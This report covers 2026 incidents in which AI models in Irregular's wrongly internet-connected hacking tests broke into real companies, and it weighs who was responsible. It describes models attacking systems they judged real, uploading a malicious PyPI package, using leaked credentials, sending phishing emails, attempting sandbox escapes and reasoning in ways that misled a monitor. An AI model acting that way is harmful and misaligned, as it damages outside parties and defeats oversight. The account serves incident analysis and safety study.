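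Even a paid outsider can find problems that a developer has missed. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, found that an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. That version had one layer of its safeguards switched off, and versions with the full safeguards always refused. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request even without that layer.

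Government testers don't depend on developers for their income. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a government department, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network whose designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got through the network with its cyber safeguards disabled. This supports OpenAI's high estimate of the model's abilities. But AISI may not be a fully separate check on Irregular's methods, because Irregular says that the UK government uses SOLVE.

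A paid evaluator may also be reluctant to tell the public about its clients' problems. After a fault in Irregular's test environment let models break into real systems, a reporter asked whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details. According to Constantin, Irregular had already told Google in late July that Google was among those affected.

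## The 2026 tests that reached real computer systems

In these capture-the-flag tests, models searched for hidden information in simulations of fictional companies. The models were told they had no internet access, but Irregular's evaluation environment had a live connection. Some models that could not find the information inside the simulation kept looking outside it and broke into real companies' systems.

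### Anthropic's July account

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular's fault played no part in that incident. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to break-ins at three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then had not noticed the break-ins.

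Each of the three incidents involved a different model and a different fictional scenario. In the first, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company in four runs and broke into it, taking credentials and gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic considered this the most serious impact. In all four runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it wrote that the real company must be part of the exercise.

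Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for less than an hour, but 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic later concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.

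The third model was an internal research model. When it could no longer reach its simulated target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets online and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the company as real and stopped.

These tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, so those harmed were outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model behaves differently from how its developer wants. It also noted that the newest of the three models had behaved best. This was consistent with the idea that more advanced models respond more appropriately, though Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

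### What changed in September

In September Anthropic raised the count to four incidents and seven runs. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and found nothing else as severe.

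The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside party's machine, where it changed settings and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. The company had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers now tested those beliefs in other ways and identified two failings: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

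The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model each response it had received from the systems it contacted, without any context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also restarted the run at two points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its route to PyPI only when the researchers inserted a plain statement that the host was on the public internet.

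The research model's decision to stop now looks more like chance. When the researchers restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. But when its instructions let it end a broken task without penalty, it always stopped within four turns of finding its target gone.

Permission affected Opus 4.7's behaviour much more than evidence that the company was a long-established business, which made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the site from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the actions completely.

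Anthropic then built three simulated scenarios to compare its models. In the one based on the Hugging Face attack, none of the production models it tested repeated the attack. The table below gives results from the other two. One was a capture-the-flag test that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems, and the other was a set of coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

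| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, capture-the-flag test | Runs with an escape attempt, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. But they did somewhat worse on the capture-the-flag test than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs, so the results don't show steady improvement. Anthropic advises against reading much into the exact order. An automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had stated that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

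Anthropic could not find a single cause of the model's behaviour in its training. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them because employees found it much more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. It now believes that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the behaviour.

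### Four disclosures of one fault

OpenAI (2026) followed Anthropic with its own disclosure on 4 August. One of its models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed a break-in at an outside company the same week, which Calcalist reported on 6 August as the third known case of the same error. Constantin reported on 19 September that Google, the last of the four companies, had confirmed that Gemini broke into three companies' systems during tests in May. Google had thought the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

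Irregular confirmed that all four companies' disclosures concerned the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. OpenAI says Irregular told it on 29 July. Anthropic, by contrast, was the one to alert Irregular, on 27 July.

The published dates of the incidents conflict. Constantin places them all in May, which is right for Google's but cannot be right for Anthropic's. Anthropic's July account dated its earliest incidents to April, and it later found one from January that used the same opening to the internet as the research model's incident. The research model may have run in June, because its written reasoning mentions June 2026 as the apparent date. The environment was therefore open, at least some of the time, for four months or more before anyone noticed.

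Adding up the disclosures doesn't give the number of victims either, because more than one may involve the same victim. Irregular found that models from several customers had targeted the same domain. When Opus 4.7 broke into its target, it came across user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI models had left there.

### The dispute over responsibility

Anthropic said in July that both it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents. Either could have checked every route to the internet before testing began, watched the logs during the tests, or reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. Anthropic also did not specify in its prompts which systems were off limits. It blamed the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but did not explain who had misunderstood what.

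Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes the problem to a single test scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee get into a company database. Irregular's engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to anyone, but this time they missed a little-known real domain, which the firm blamed on "human oversight". The models' instructions gave the correct addresses inside the simulation, and nearly all the models stayed within it.

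The incidents had the open connection in common. The matching name explains only part of what happened, since Anthropic had described three different scenarios and the PyPI upload did not depend on a company's name.

Irregular said that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, which made them hard to spot. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this: six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before each model's release, so even a very rare failure will eventually occur.

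Critics objected most to what Irregular left out of its account. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the firm never gave a total number of incidents and instead wrote of "several" and "a handful". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in the account, which had no dates and named nobody responsible for the fixes. These are fair criticisms, especially of a firm whose business is careful testing. The Record was less fair in saying that Irregular had not stated whether it notified the affected third parties, because the firm's published account says they were notified.

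Irregular disabled the affected test and reviewed its logs. It promised more manual review of what models do, a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, written agreement with customers on how each test is set up, and a fresh check of fictional names before every run. It also planned a white paper on safe testing. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that the firm gave few details of how it fixed the original fault.

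Irregular argues that some tests need a controlled internet connection, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But a person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the company has cut the models off from the internet entirely for now, and will not reconnect them until it has a new way of containing them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

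Omer Nevo, Irregular's chief technology officer, was fairly contrite in August, when he told Calcalist (*We still have a lot to improve*) that there was more research to do on preventing damage. By September he was more confident. He told Globes (*Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, 2026) that the firm had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, though he gave that interview before Google's case became public. Globes had reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular.

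Nevo also told Globes that neither scientists nor the industry yet had the answers. That may be true of containing much stronger models, but it explains this fault poorly. Irregular had written in August that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind. In November, Dan Lahav told a Bloomberg conference in London that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the firm had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. If the fix took a day, a proper check in January could have prevented all the known break-ins that followed.

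### Was it only a supplier's error?

Constantin argues that the story would be about what AI can do if four developers had lost control of four models, but that a single badly configured test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers. There is good support for this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated. Its models, which had been told to attack something as part of a capture-the-flag test, kept to the task of finding the hidden information and did not try to conceal what they were doing.

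The false statement about internet access does not excuse Opus 4.7, which recognised that the company was real and attacked it anyway. Mythos 5 has a better excuse, but still a weak one, because it tried to get money for a phone number it needed to open an account, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

Models also behaved differently in the same situation. When Anthropic's researchers went back to the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, Opus 4.7 held back on its next turn about 17 per cent of the time, and Mythos 5.1 about 82 per cent. Google's models stopped once they realised that they were breaking into a real website, according to Globes. Irregular maintained that the episode showed nothing notable about any particular model's capabilities or behaviour. That is reasonable for capabilities,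 since the site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken into it, but much less convincing for whether a model chooses to do so.

Models also reached real systems in separate tests at AISI, the British government institute. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and told them which networks they could attack. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless used outside accounts and services without permission. According to Martin, Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers. The instructions were again incomplete, because AISI had not specified how the models could use the internet, but in these tests nobody had told the models that they were offline.

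The harm at the companies Irregular's tests reached therefore would not have happened without the supplier's error, but correcting that error does not change how the models behave. Monitoring may also miss the problem. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions instead of about 1 per cent.

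Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people judge its models, although its September findings were much less flattering than its July ones. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

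The break-ins may also have legal consequences under computer misuse and data protection laws. In August The Record reported that it was unclear whether any regulator or police force had opened an investigation. Neither Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they had notified regulators or whether any affected company was considering legal action.
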